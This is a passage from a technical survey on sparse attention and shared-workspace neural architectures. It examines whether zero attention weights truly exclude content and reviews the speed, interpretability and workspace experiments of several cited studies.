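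These results also don't test a shared selection. In DashAttention, heads that share keys and values must read the same blocks, but they read every block that any of them selected, so one head's selection never excludes another's.

### Speed

The most reliable benefit of sparse attention is speed, but zeros alone do not provide it, because a program normally has to score every position before it can find the entmax threshold and identify the zero weights. In 2019, Correia and colleagues' sparse transformers trained at 90% of softmax speed with a fixed $\alpha$ and 75% with a learned one. The AdaSplash programs have since made training much faster, but full entmax is still slow when a model generates text. Duarte and colleagues found that it took about twice as long as softmax with a million tokens in memory.

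Exact sparsity saves time only if the program predicts which positions will get zero weight before it reads them. Duarte and colleagues' threshold estimate does this from a few statistics about each block, and makes entmax 2.88 times as fast as full softmax at a million tokens. At shorter lengths, computing the estimate offsets more of the time saved.

Reports of sparse attention often quote speed and accuracy from different settings. Huang and colleagues' method ran up to 3.36 times as fast as a fast version of softmax attention when generating text after 96,000 tokens and skipping about 94% of the blocks. They report accuracy close to full softmax at 16,000 tokens and 75% sparsity, where the method generated text 1.54 times as fast and read the prompt 1.34 times as fast. The largest model's HELMET average fell from 46.9 at 75% sparsity to 39.4 at about 90%.

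## Whether a zero weight keeps the losing content out

The argument for exact zeros covered only a losing content's direct contribution to a head's output. Whether the content can still affect the model's answer also matters for interpretability, one of the main reasons researchers give for using sparse attention. If a zero weight kept a content out, the support would list everything the model had used, so experiments on interpretability also test whether a zero weight excludes a content.

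### Routes around a zero weight

Suppose a head gives token C a weight of zero when it computes its output for token A. C can still influence A in at least three ways:

- Another head in the same layer gives C some weight.
- A reads C in an earlier or later layer.
- A reads a different token, B, that has already read C.

A token that one head excludes can still get through another. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads. If each head gave weight to a random 5% of the tokens, the chance that all 144 heads excluded a particular token would be $0.95^{144}$, or about 0.0006. Real heads don't choose at random, and their choices overlap, but a model can still have 95% zeros in every head and exclude almost nothing overall.

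Researchers who want to block a connection have to allow for the other layers too. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) tests whether information about the intermediate answer to a two-step question passes between two positions in a model. The test sets the score for that pair to minus infinity, which forces the weight to zero. It does this in a window of layers at once, because earlier work had found that information moves between positions over several layers.

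The route through B needs a calculation. Suppose that in one layer B gives a weight of 0.25 to C and 0.75 to itself. In the next layer A gives 0.75 to B, 0.25 to itself and nothing to C. If A has not read C before, the amount of C that reaches A is

$$0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$$

or about 0.19. In general, the amount is a sum over every token $j$ that A might read:

$$r_{AC} = \sum_j p^{(2)}_{Aj}\, p^{(1)}_{jC}$$

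The amount of token C's content that reaches token A through two layers of attention is zero only if every token that A reads in the second layer gave C zero weight in the first. Sharper attention doesn't help, because if both layers used hard attention, with token B choosing C in the first and A choosing B in the second, the amount would rise to 1.

The calculation replaces each token's vector with an average at every layer, whereas a real layer adds the average to the residual stream. Adding it leaves C's coefficient at 0.1875 but increases B's, so C's contribution drops from a third of B's to a seventh. The value matrices can also strengthen or weaken C's content. The figure of 0.19 therefore measures how much of C the attention weights pass along, not how much A can use.

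Some models depend on this route. In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the nearest $W$ tokens and gives everything older a weight of zero. According to *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), each layer can still carry information another $W - 1$ positions. With a window of 1,024 tokens and 32 layers, a token could in principle influence another one 32,736 positions later. How much information survives over that distance has to be measured. *CItruS* (2024) points out that after only a few window lengths, a model may lose information that it needs in a particular layer.

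A zero weight can itself carry information. *InversionView* (2024) reports on a first-layer head in a model that does arithmetic. On one input the head attended to a single tens digit, yet its output also revealed that another tens digit was between 4 and 8. No other token could have relayed this, because there was no earlier layer. Presumably a digit outside that range would have drawn some attention, so the lack of attention narrowed the possibilities. A zero from sparsemax is informative in the same way. If sparsemax gives all the weight to one of two tokens, the other's score must be at least 1 lower. Any selection based on content has this property, including selection for a workspace, so a reasonable exclusion condition has to allow it.

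### Sparse attention and influential words

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse attention picks out a small set of influential words. Their models classified IMDb film reviews and sentences from the SST dataset as positive or negative, and sorted newsgroup posts (20News) into two topics. In each model, an encoder turned every word into a vector, and an attention step then averaged these vectors. The encoder was either a BiLSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, or a small transformer with two layers of one head each. Both encoders mix information between words, so each vector could already contain information about other words before attention chose among them.

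They measured a word's influence in two ways. The gradient measure asks how strongly the output $f$ responds to a small change in the word's embedding $x_i$, as a share of the total for all words:

$$g_i = \frac{\lVert \partial f / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial f / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

The leave-one-out measure removes the word and records how far the prediction moves, again as a share of the total. The entropy of these shares, as a fraction of its maximum, measures how widely influence was spread. It is 0 if one word has all the influence and 1 if every word has the same amount.

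Meister and colleagues first applied the entropy measure to the internal vectors to estimate how many words influence each one. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. On IMDb, both encoders averaged 0.72 with sparsemax. In a 200-word review, that would correspond to equal influence from about 45 words, so selecting one internal vector is very different from selecting one word. Sparsemax had a lower average entropy than softmax in five of six comparisons, though mostly by less than one standard deviation, so the averages don't support their suggestion that sparse attention may encourage even more mixing.

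Next they compared the attention weights with influence on the prediction. The table gives their results for the gradient measure as Kendall correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Encoder and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Internal vectors, softmax | Internal vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
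| BiLSTM, 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

With sparsemax and a BiLSTM, the weights were a nearly perfect guide to which internal vectors mattered. This follows partly from arithmetic, because a vector with zero weight cannot affect the output through the attention step. This exclusion is real, but it applies to internal vectors, not words. For words, sparsemax made the weights a worse guide in four of the six comparisons. On the leave-one-out measure, three comparisons were better and three were worse. The clearest decline was on IMDb, where the correlation with word influence fell as attention became sparser.

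One of their conclusions contradicts the correlations they report. They correlated $\lambda$, the parameter that controls sparsity in sparsegen (Laha and colleagues' variant of sparsemax), with the entropy of the words' influence on the prediction. The correlations were all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94, and the paper concludes that influence becomes more spread out as attention becomes sparser. But by their own definition a larger $\lambda$ makes attention sparser, so a negative correlation means that influence becomes more concentrated. Either the signs or their interpretation must therefore be wrong. The version published at the ACL conference in August 2021 has the same signs and interpretation as the preprint.

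If the signs are right, sparse attention narrowed the set of influential words somewhat. The correlations don't measure how much, since even −0.94 could describe a steady but tiny decrease. The main finding holds either way, because the entropy stayed high at every level of sparsity tested, and no setting produced a small set of influential words.

They also repeated an experiment from earlier work that shows how information can move to a different position. They trained a BiLSTM's attention weights to differ as much as possible from those of a normally trained model. With the rest of the network frozen, accuracy on IMDb fell from 90% to 76%. When they trained the whole network the same way, the weights ended up just as different but accuracy stayed at 90%. The encoder had probably learned to put the useful information at the positions that now received high weights.

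### Sparse attention as a message

In their preprint, Meister and colleagues acknowledge a contrary result. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, judged explanations by how well they communicate. A classifier labels a text, an explainer selects some of its words, and a simple model called the layperson predicts the classifier's label from those words alone, without their order. The success rate is the share of texts for which the prediction matches the classifier's label.

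When the explainer sent the words with the most attention, the success rate on a language inference task was 78.7% for softmax and 82.9% for sparsemax. The rates were 84.2% and 85.2% on SST, and 97.6% and 95.9% on news topics. Treviso and Martins caution that success rates are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier, and the softmax and sparsemax models are different classifiers. A higher rate for sparsemax could therefore mean that its classifier is easier to predict, rather than better explained by its attention.

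Sparsity gave people no clear advantage either. Two annotators guessed labels for 200 texts from each of two datasets. When they saw the five most attended words from an IMDb review, their guesses matched the classifier 89.25% of the time for softmax and 89.0% for sparsemax. With four words on the inference task, the rates were 72.0% for softmax and 68.25% for sparsemax. Showing every word with nonzero sparsemax weight, about eight words, raised the sparsemax rate to 72.25%.

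These results are compatible with Meister and colleagues' findings. A reader who sees "terrible" and "boring" can guess a review's label even if fifty other words also affected the classifier. Treviso and Martins' most successful explainer for human readers on IMDb was a separate network, trained together with a layperson, which reached 96.75% with 2.7 words on average. Its training encouraged it to reflect the classifier's internal state, but its choice of words did not affect the classifier's decision.

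The two papers disagree about faithfulness, whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its decision. Treviso and Martins argue that sparse attention is more faithful by construction, since the mechanism that selects the words also influences the decision. But their text classifiers, like Meister and colleagues' BiLSTMs, run the whole text through a recurrent network before attention selects any words, so a word with zero weight can still affect its neighbours' vectors.

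Selecting words before the classifier reads them would close that route. Treviso and Martins compared two earlier models that do this, and both were less accurate than softmax attention on long reviews. They scored 87.0% and 91.1% on IMDb, against 91.8% for softmax, and 70.1% and 74.4% on Yelp, against 75.8%. The choice of words can still carry information, because a selector that has read the whole text could pass on "the" for positive reviews and "a" for negative ones. Treviso and Martins guarded against such codes by forbidding their jointly trained explainer to send very common words.

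In a later thesis, *Selective Sparsity for Explainability with Applications to Translation Quality Estimation*, Treviso (2023) still maintains that sparsity helps identify influential words, and adds that it helps identify the relevant attention heads.

### Head specialization under entmax

It is easier to show that sparsity clarifies what a single head does. Correia and colleagues studied this in their translation models, and say they were more interested in how heads behave than in explaining predictions. Some heads attend to the previous token. The median weight these heads gave it was 93.5% with softmax, 94.4% with 1.5-entmax and 95.9% when each head learned its own $\alpha$.

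Another head merged the pieces of words that the tokenizer had split. It usually attended to the current token, but when that token was part of a split word, it often spread its weight over the two or three neighbouring pieces. Correia and colleagues scored heads on how much attention went between pieces of the same word. The two best heads with a learned $\alpha$ scored 88.5% and 89.8%, and no softmax head scored above 80%.

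Not every attention head with a clear role needed zero weights. One head detected questions by attending from words like "what" to the question mark at the end of the sentence. In the model that learned $\alpha$, this head's value was 1.05, very close to softmax, and it gave the question mark 99.5% of its weight. The equivalent head gave it 98.5% in the softmax model and 97.0% in the 1.5-entmax model.

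Correia and colleagues also measured how much the $H$ heads in a layer disagree:

$$\text{disagreement} = \mathcal{H}\Bigl(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} p_h\Bigr) - \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathcal{H}(p_h)$$

Here $p_h$ is the list of weights from head $h$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the Shannon entropy. The measure is zero when all heads have the same weights and high when each one concentrates on a different token. Heads disagreed more in both sparse models than in the softmax model. This makes the heads easier to tell apart, but together they also cover more tokens, which partly undoes the exclusion within each head.

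### Removing connections throughout a model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, applied sparsity to every attention layer of existing language models. They count a connection, or edge, each time a head lets one token read another. Their method keeps the softmax weight $p_{ij}$ and multiplies it by a random gate $A_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1:

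$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\bigl(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\bigr), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_{ij}\, v_j$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the match between query and key into the probability that the gate opens. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of edges, which training tries to minimize while keeping the text-prediction loss at or below a target $\tau$:

$$\max_{\mu > 0}\, \min_\theta \Bigl[\sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell| + \mu\,(\text{loss} - \tau)\Bigr]$$

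Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $|A_\ell|$ for the number of open gates in layer $\ell$. The multiplier $\mu$ automatically falls when the loss is below the target, which makes the pressure to remove edges relatively stronger, and rises when the loss is above the target, which gives prediction priority.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
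| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss (reached within 0.01) | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The targets allow perplexity to rise by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo, and OLMo largely kept its benchmark scores. In a preliminary test with longer inputs, Draye and colleagues trained dense and sparse versions of a Llama model with a context of 8,192 tokens. The sparse version used about 0.4% of its edges and found a hidden passkey 92.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the dense version.

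A 64-token text has 2,080 pairs in which a token can attend to itself or an earlier token. If the 0.22% refers to these pairs, an average GPT-2 head uses only four or five of them, so most tokens attend to nothing in that head. The gates can thus leave the channel empty, which a workspace needs and sparsemax and top-k cannot do. Draye and colleagues also found that dense GPT-2 put a large share of its attention on the first token in later layers, while in the sparse model this share fell to about zero from layer 5 on.

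In another respect the gates exclude less than sparsemax does. A position with a closed gate can't pass on its value vector, but its score still counts in the softmax denominator and can reduce the winner's weight. In the four-score example, if only the first gate is open, the first position has a weight of 0.532, not 1. Raising the second score from 1.5 to 1.7 lowers that weight to 0.497, even if the second gate stays closed.

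Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits, the smallest sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. On a prompt that leads to the right answer, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on an altered prompt that leads to a wrong answer. They ranked the components by the size of the effect, kept the top-ranked ones and froze the rest, and counted how many they needed to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

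Dense GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads to copy a letter from a repeated string, while the sparse version needed 9. The other tasks included identifying which of two people receives a gift, choosing a year later than a given one, and completing the documentation for a computer function. On these, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

They found a similar difference when they traced how one internal feature affects another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the effect that features for "large" had on the answer "small". In the dense model, it took more than forty heads to carry the same share.

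### Single layers and whole circuits

These results can be reconciled with Meister and colleagues' because the two studies asked different questions. Meister and colleagues asked whether the weights in one attention step identify the influential words, but information had already moved between words before that step. Draye and colleagues traced connections through all the layers and penalized edges in every layer, including any that would carry information from C to B in the three-token example.

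A small model that Draye and colleagues trained to add two-digit numbers illustrates the difference. In the first layer, each answer digit receives information from the two digits to be added. In the second, it receives the carry only if there is one. The second layer's weights alone would show that the model used the carry, but not which digits produced it.

Draye and colleagues did not measure how many input words influence an answer. A circuit of nine heads could still combine information from many words, so their findings don't contradict the high entropies that Meister and colleagues reported. When they compared the most important heads before and after sparse training on two tasks, only 40 to 50% were the same, so the small circuits are not just the old ones with unimportant parts removed. The sparse model is easier to explain, but an explanation of it may not apply to the original.

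Exact zeros are useful for tracing how content moves through a whole model. If no chain of open gates leads from a token to the answer, the token's content cannot reach it through attention, whereas with softmax some chain always exists. But such complete exclusion may be rare. If the open gates in GPT-2 were scattered at random, about 27% of token pairs would be directly connected in at least one of the 144 heads, and longer chains would connect many more.

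An exact zero also stays zero under any later rescaling, whereas a small value can be amplified. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design called SoLU, which used a softmax to make the neurons in a layer compete. The losing neurons were only weakly active, but their activity still carried information, and a later normalization step could amplify it.

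However, circuits are rarely complete. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that few circuits are sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once. Draye and colleagues set their threshold at 90% and warn against treating sparse circuits as full explanations. A token that appears to have lost could still influence the answer through components outside the circuit.

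## Whether hard selection matters once the workspace is shared

In an ordinary transformer, a token that one head excludes can still influence the output by another route, so it is hard to tell how much a zero weight contributes to selection across the whole system. Some networks have an explicit workspace, a small memory through which the other parts communicate. What enters that memory affects every part that reads it, and researchers can switch between soft and hard competition while keeping the selection shared. If exact zeros matter for a workspace, switching should change these networks' performance.

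### Writing to shared slots and reading from them

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, built an influential example. They call the parts that have to communicate specialists. In a transformer, each position is a specialist, and in some recurrent networks each of several modules is one. The workspace consists of a few slots, each holding one vector. In the transformer version it replaces attention between positions, and each layer goes through four steps:

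1. Each slot produces a query from its current content, and each specialist produces a key and a value from its own state.
2. The specialists compete to write. The layer matches their keys against the slots' queries and turns the scores into weights, using either softmax or top-k.
3. Each slot combines the weighted average of the specialists' values with its old content.
4. Each specialist produces a query of its own, reads a softmax-weighted average of the slots and adds it to its state.

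The new material for slot $j$ is

$$\tilde{m}_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the value of specialist $i$. The weights $w_{ji}$ come from queries and keys as in ordinary attention, but the queries belong to the slots instead of the positions. With 1,000 positions and eight slots, a head computes eight sets of writing weights, where ordinary attention would compute 1,000.

Suppose four specialists with the scores from the earlier example compete for a single slot. With softmax, 2.6% of what enters the slot comes from the last specialist, and every reader receives it. Top-2 admits only the first two specialists, so no reader receives the others' values. A zero weight here keeps a value out of what every specialist reads, which a zero in an ordinary attention head cannot do.

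However, the design still leaves some of the selection to each specialist that reads the workspace. With eight slots, two specialists can weight the slots differently and receive quite different mixtures. They are certain to draw on the same content only if there is a single slot, because softmax over one item always gives it a weight of 1.

The number of slots limits how many vectors the workspace holds, while $k$ limits how many specialists can write to them. Under softmax, a thousand specialists can contribute to one slot, so having few slots does not by itself limit the number of contents in the workspace.

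Even top-k does not exclude losers completely. A slot updates its content $m_j$ by

$$m_j^{\text{new}} = I \times \tanh(\tilde{m}_j) + F \times m_j^{\text{old}}$$

where the gates $I$ and $F$ are between 0 and 1 and control how much new material enters and how much old material stays. Goyal and colleagues compute both gates partly from an average over the inputs to all the specialists, including those that lost. A loser therefore can't write its value, but it can affect how strongly the winners' values replace what was there. The totals that Blum and Blum's machine broadcasts with each winning chunk are a similar exception.

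The slots keep their contents from one layer to the next, and those contents produce the queries for the next competition. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues look for this kind of influence in a stream of workspace contents. When Goyal and colleagues instead reset the workspace at every layer, their network learned much more slowly to answer questions about coloured shapes.

### Soft and hard competition on the same task

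The clearest comparison of the two rules uses CATER, a set of videos in which objects move around a six-by-six grid and sometimes cover one another. The network must predict which cell contains a particular object in the last frame. Goyal and colleagues trained a transformer with ordinary attention and two versions with an eight-slot workspace. In one version, positions competed through softmax to write to the workspace, and in the other, only five positions could write to it.

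| Model | Correct cell ranked first | Correct cell among the first five |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 70.83 ± 0.44% | 87.8 ± 0.08% |
| Workspace, softmax | 71.33 ± 0.34% | 88.3 ± 0.05% |
| Workspace, top-k with k = 5 | 71.07 ± 0.04% | 88.6 ± 0.49% |

Soft competition was 0.26 points ahead on the first measure, and hard competition was 0.3 points ahead on the second. Both gaps are smaller than the larger of the two reported spreads, so there is no sign that hard selection mattered. The workspace added at most 0.8 points on either measure.

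The experiment was also a weak test of hard selection. Goyal and colleagues reduced each video to 50 frames and joined them in groups of five, so the transformer read a sequence of only ten items. With $k = 5$, half of them could write. The paper describes one set of selected specialists, but if each slot applied the limit to its own scores, two slots could admit all ten items. When the object is visible throughout a video, the last item alone contains the answer. A task with hundreds of items, only a few of them relevant, would be a much better test.

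An appendix adds a comparison on next-word prediction in Wikipedia articles. The network divides the vector at each position into four parts, called mechanisms, which communicate through two slots. With top-k, only two of the four can write to the slots. Perplexity on held-out articles was lowest with top-k, higher with softmax competition and highest when the mechanisms communicated in pairs. Goyal and colleagues conclude that sparsity helps. They show only training curves, not final scores, so it is difficult to judge whether the advantage exceeds the variation between runs.

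This result also concerns a different sort of exclusion, because the competition excludes parts of one token's vector rather than whole tokens. For tasks where a network generates a sequence from left to right, Goyal and colleagues allow a separate workspace for each position, so that no position receives information from later ones. Their language model does this, so a text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 workspaces, each with its own competition. Tokens still exchange information through ordinary self-attention. The mechanisms at one position share a selection, but each position has a separate one, as in a sparse transformer.

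### The number of slots

Capacity made a much larger difference in another experiment. Goyal and colleagues added a workspace to SCOFF, a recurrent network that represents objects separately, and trained it to predict the movement of bouncing balls. They varied the number of slots and scored how well the network assigned different balls to different parts of its representation, from about 0 for a random separation to 1 for a perfect one.

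| Slots | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

The results favour a workspace of intermediate size. Goyal and colleagues take the decline at ten slots as support for a communication channel of limited bandwidth, but a workspace with two slots did worse than no workspace. The best size may depend on the scene. The dataset had versions with three, four and six to eight balls, and a network that tracks each ball plausibly needs about as many slots as there are balls.

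The two experiments can't establish that capacity matters and hardness does not, because they used different networks, tasks and measures, and neither varied both properties. The CATER models always had eight slots, nearly as many as there were items to write. With one or two slots, leakage from losing positions might have done more damage, or softmax might have helped by letting several useful positions share a slot.

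These networks are also small and old, and their advantages have not held up everywhere. In *Associative Transformer*, Sun, Ochiai and colleagues (2023) retrained several versions of Goyal and colleagues' design on three image-classification tasks. A version with 16.6 million parameters averaged 68.66% accuracy, while an ordinary vision transformer with 14.9 million averaged 77.40%. One of the three tasks was recognising equilateral triangles, where Goyal and colleagues had found that a workspace helped. On questions about relations between shapes, the workspace model scored higher, with 73.43% against 51.75% for the small vision transformer and 63.35% for a far larger one. A shared bottleneck may help when a task depends on a few objects but hurt when it depends on the whole image.

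### A case where the hard rule made a large difference

Sun and colleagues report the strongest result for hard selection. Their Associative Transformer keeps ordinary self-attention and adds a workspace layer with 32 slots in most experiments. Each slot selects image patches by top-k and updates its content slowly, with about a tenth of each update coming from new material. All the patches then read from the slots. In one test, they replaced the top-k step with dense attention:

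| Version of the small model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Triangles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k writing | 83.34% | 56.30% | 99.47% | 79.70% |
| Dense attention | 75.40% | 46.53% | 93.33% | 71.75% |
| No workspace layer | 79.53% | 53.19% | 99.47% | 77.40% |

The paper reports an average of 73.75% for dense attention, but the three scores average 71.75%. By either figure, the model with a dense-attention workspace scored lower than the model with no workspace, while the model with hard selection scored higher. The gaps on individual tasks are several times the reported spread, unlike those on CATER.

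The size of the pool probably explains much of the difference. During training, the layer combines patches from all the images in a batch, and in one setting it selects 512 patches from about 32,800. Under softmax, if all the other patches in a pool that size had equal scores, one patch would need to score about 15 higher to keep 99% of the weight. A slot with dense attention would therefore tend towards an average over unrelated images. Sun and colleagues did not compare top-k with a sharper softmax, which recovered nearly all of sparsemax's advantage in Vasylenko and colleagues' maximum-finding task. Their result shows that a shared memory can need a way to suppress many low-scoring patches, but not that the weights of those patches must be exactly zero.

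The training loss also includes a penalty that discourages the layer from persistently excluding the same patches. The penalty is lowest when every patch receives the same total attention and the slots select every patch equally often. Removing it lowered average accuracy from 79.70% to 78.68%. So the model did best when each slot was selective but the slots together covered many patches, much as heads spread their choices in a sparse transformer.

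A more serious limitation is that the workspace stops changing when training ends. During testing, the model reads from fixed slots and cannot add anything from the current image to them. The competition affects what the network stores as it learns, whereas a global workspace selects among current contents. Top-k may simply have produced more distinct stored patterns. Resetting the slots at the start of each training epoch lowered the score by only about 0.6 points.

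### A broadcast that mixes every message

The opposite design gives up exclusion and keeps a single broadcast. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules that can communicate only through a workspace. One module reads records of who holds which object, and another reads records of where each person is. The remaining two have no records. For each word of an answer, the modules go through four rounds. In every round, each module $e$ writes a packet $p_e$ of 640 numbers, and all of them receive the same mixture:

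$$b = \sum_e \pi_e\, p_e$$

The weights $\pi_e$ come from a softmax over the four modules and a "null" option whose packet is all zeros. If the null option gets a weight of 0.9, the real packets share the remaining 0.1, so the model can keep the workspace nearly empty when no module has anything useful to send. But the softmax never excludes a packet completely, and the broadcast can contain several at once.

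He and Wu tested whether the modules use what they receive. Suppose the question is "Where is the football?" In one input, Jeff has the ball and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the ball and is in the kitchen. He and Wu ran the first input but replaced the packet from the module that tracks who holds what with that module's packet from the second. The answer would still be "room" if the location module ignored the new packet, "kitchen" if it passed on an answer contained in the packet, and "hospital" if it looked up Bill in its own records.

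The model gave this third answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the replacement. In a variant with three receiving modules, each with different records, a single packet led all three to the matching answers in 84% of cases. A soft mixture is therefore enough for a broadcast that several processes use differently.

The competition turned out to be unnecessary. He and Wu trained further models with every module's weight fixed at one fifth and the rest assigned to the null option. These models still used the broadcast in the same way, as did models whose modules sent each other messages directly and models with slots like those of Goyal and colleagues.

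This result is less surprising given how few modules there are. Two of the four have no records to report, and a packet of 640 numbers has plenty of room for two messages. If the messages point in different directions, a receiver can pick out the one it needs, as later layers of Claude seem to do with J-space contents. Selection should matter more when hundreds of modules share a packet that size. He and Wu did not test this, and leave capacity limits and ignition to later work.

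He and Wu also found that a network can have a workspace and hardly use it. In another model, one module could read all the records and the output could read the workspace directly. Setting everything the modules received from the broadcast to zero left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct. Switching such a network from softmax to top-k would change almost nothing, whatever the merits of hard selection. Comparisons of the two rules therefore need a test like theirs to show that the network depends on what it selects.

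The Perceiver, a transformer variant with a shared central memory, also uses soft selection, in the form of ordinary softmax attention. *A Neuro-Mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition via Hebbian Learning* (Ororbia and Kelly, 2023) cites research that tested the Perceiver on working memory and selective attention and concluded that it implements global workspace theory. Removing any one component made it fail some of the tests. Since the intact model used softmax, the tests did not require attention weights of exactly zero.

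### Capacity without competition

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, studied the effect of workspace capacity on its own by removing competition between contents. The agents move around a small grid, see two cues and have to report both later. The cues reach the part that chooses actions only through a workspace with four slots. New content goes into the first empty slot, or overwrites one particular slot when all four are full. What stays depends on the order of arrival, and overwritten content is lost completely.

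The agents reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes with four slots, 28.1% with two, and 0% with none. Phua says this tests capacity and broadcast, not competition for access. Phua reduced the number of slots only after training, so part of the drop at two slots may have occurred because the network was trained with four, rather than because two slots are too few for two cues.

In a separate measurement, a simple classifier could read the stimulus from the agent's internal state during the delay about equally well with one, two, three or four slots, but could not read it with none. Phua loosely compares this discontinuity to ignition. The comparison is weak because removing a memory completely always removes what it stored, and because the experiment did not vary the strength of the stimulus.

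Another of Phua's results gives a better reason to care about leakage. Adding random noise with only about 4% of the signal's strength to the slots reduced correct reports from 100% to 75%. Anything that contaminates a shared workspace reaches every process that reads it, so a small trace of a losing content could do more harm there than in a single attention head. But a losing content isn't random noise, and it may be harmless or even useful. A second family of agents, with an added component for judging their own accuracy, stayed above 75% when the noise was half as strong as the signal. So training and architecture can make the reading processes tolerate contamination that selection doesn't remove.

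### Workspaces in pretrained language models

Most of these networks are too small to show whether a shared workspace would help a capable language model. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) reports that Fountas and colleagues (2026) added one to existing models. Their Global Key-Value Workspace selects components of a language model's cache of keys and values for earlier tokens, writes them to a workspace, and broadcasts the result back to all the components. This improved reasoning. Selecting fewer components kept much of the performance of a full broadcast and took less computation.

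That comparison supports selection because it saves computation, much as with DeepSeek's indexer. If excluding components had also protected the useful ones from interference, the selective version should have outperformed the full broadcast, but it only kept much of the full broadcast's performance.

In *MANAR*, Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits (2026) rebuilt attention around a similar bottleneck, in a design that can reuse the weights of a trained transformer. They report that it matches or exceeds baselines on language, vision and speech, so a shared bottleneck need not make a network worse. But the design differs from an ordinary transformer in how information travels as well as in how it is selected, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of selection.

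### Which conditions the networks meet

The table below lists separately what each design guarantees and what its experiments varied. A fixed number of slots counts as a capacity limit here, although softmax can mix any number of contents into one slot.

| Network | What decides entry | Conditions built in | Conditions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared slots (2021) | Softmax or top-k | Capacity limit, broadcast and shared selection, except with one workspace per position; exclusion of losing values with top-k | Exclusion and capacity limit, in separate experiments |
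| Associative Transformer | Top-k, during training only | Capacity limit, broadcast of fixed contents | Exclusion, during training |
| AFGW | Softmax with a null option | Shared selection, broadcast, a limit on the size of the message | Broadcast |
| Grid agents | Order of arrival | Capacity limit, exclusion by overwriting, one common store | Capacity limit |
| Global Key-Value Workspace | Selection of cache components | Broadcast, exclusion of unselected components | How much the workspace admits |

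None of these experiments tests all-or-none entry by gradually strengthening one content. Shared slots with top-k writing would be a natural setup for that test. Entry would be as abrupt as in an ordinary top-k head, but a slot can keep its content after the winner's score has fallen. That content also shapes the next query, which might favour the same specialist again. Together, these could produce both abrupt entry and the sustained activity that feedback produced in Dehaene and Changeux's simulation.
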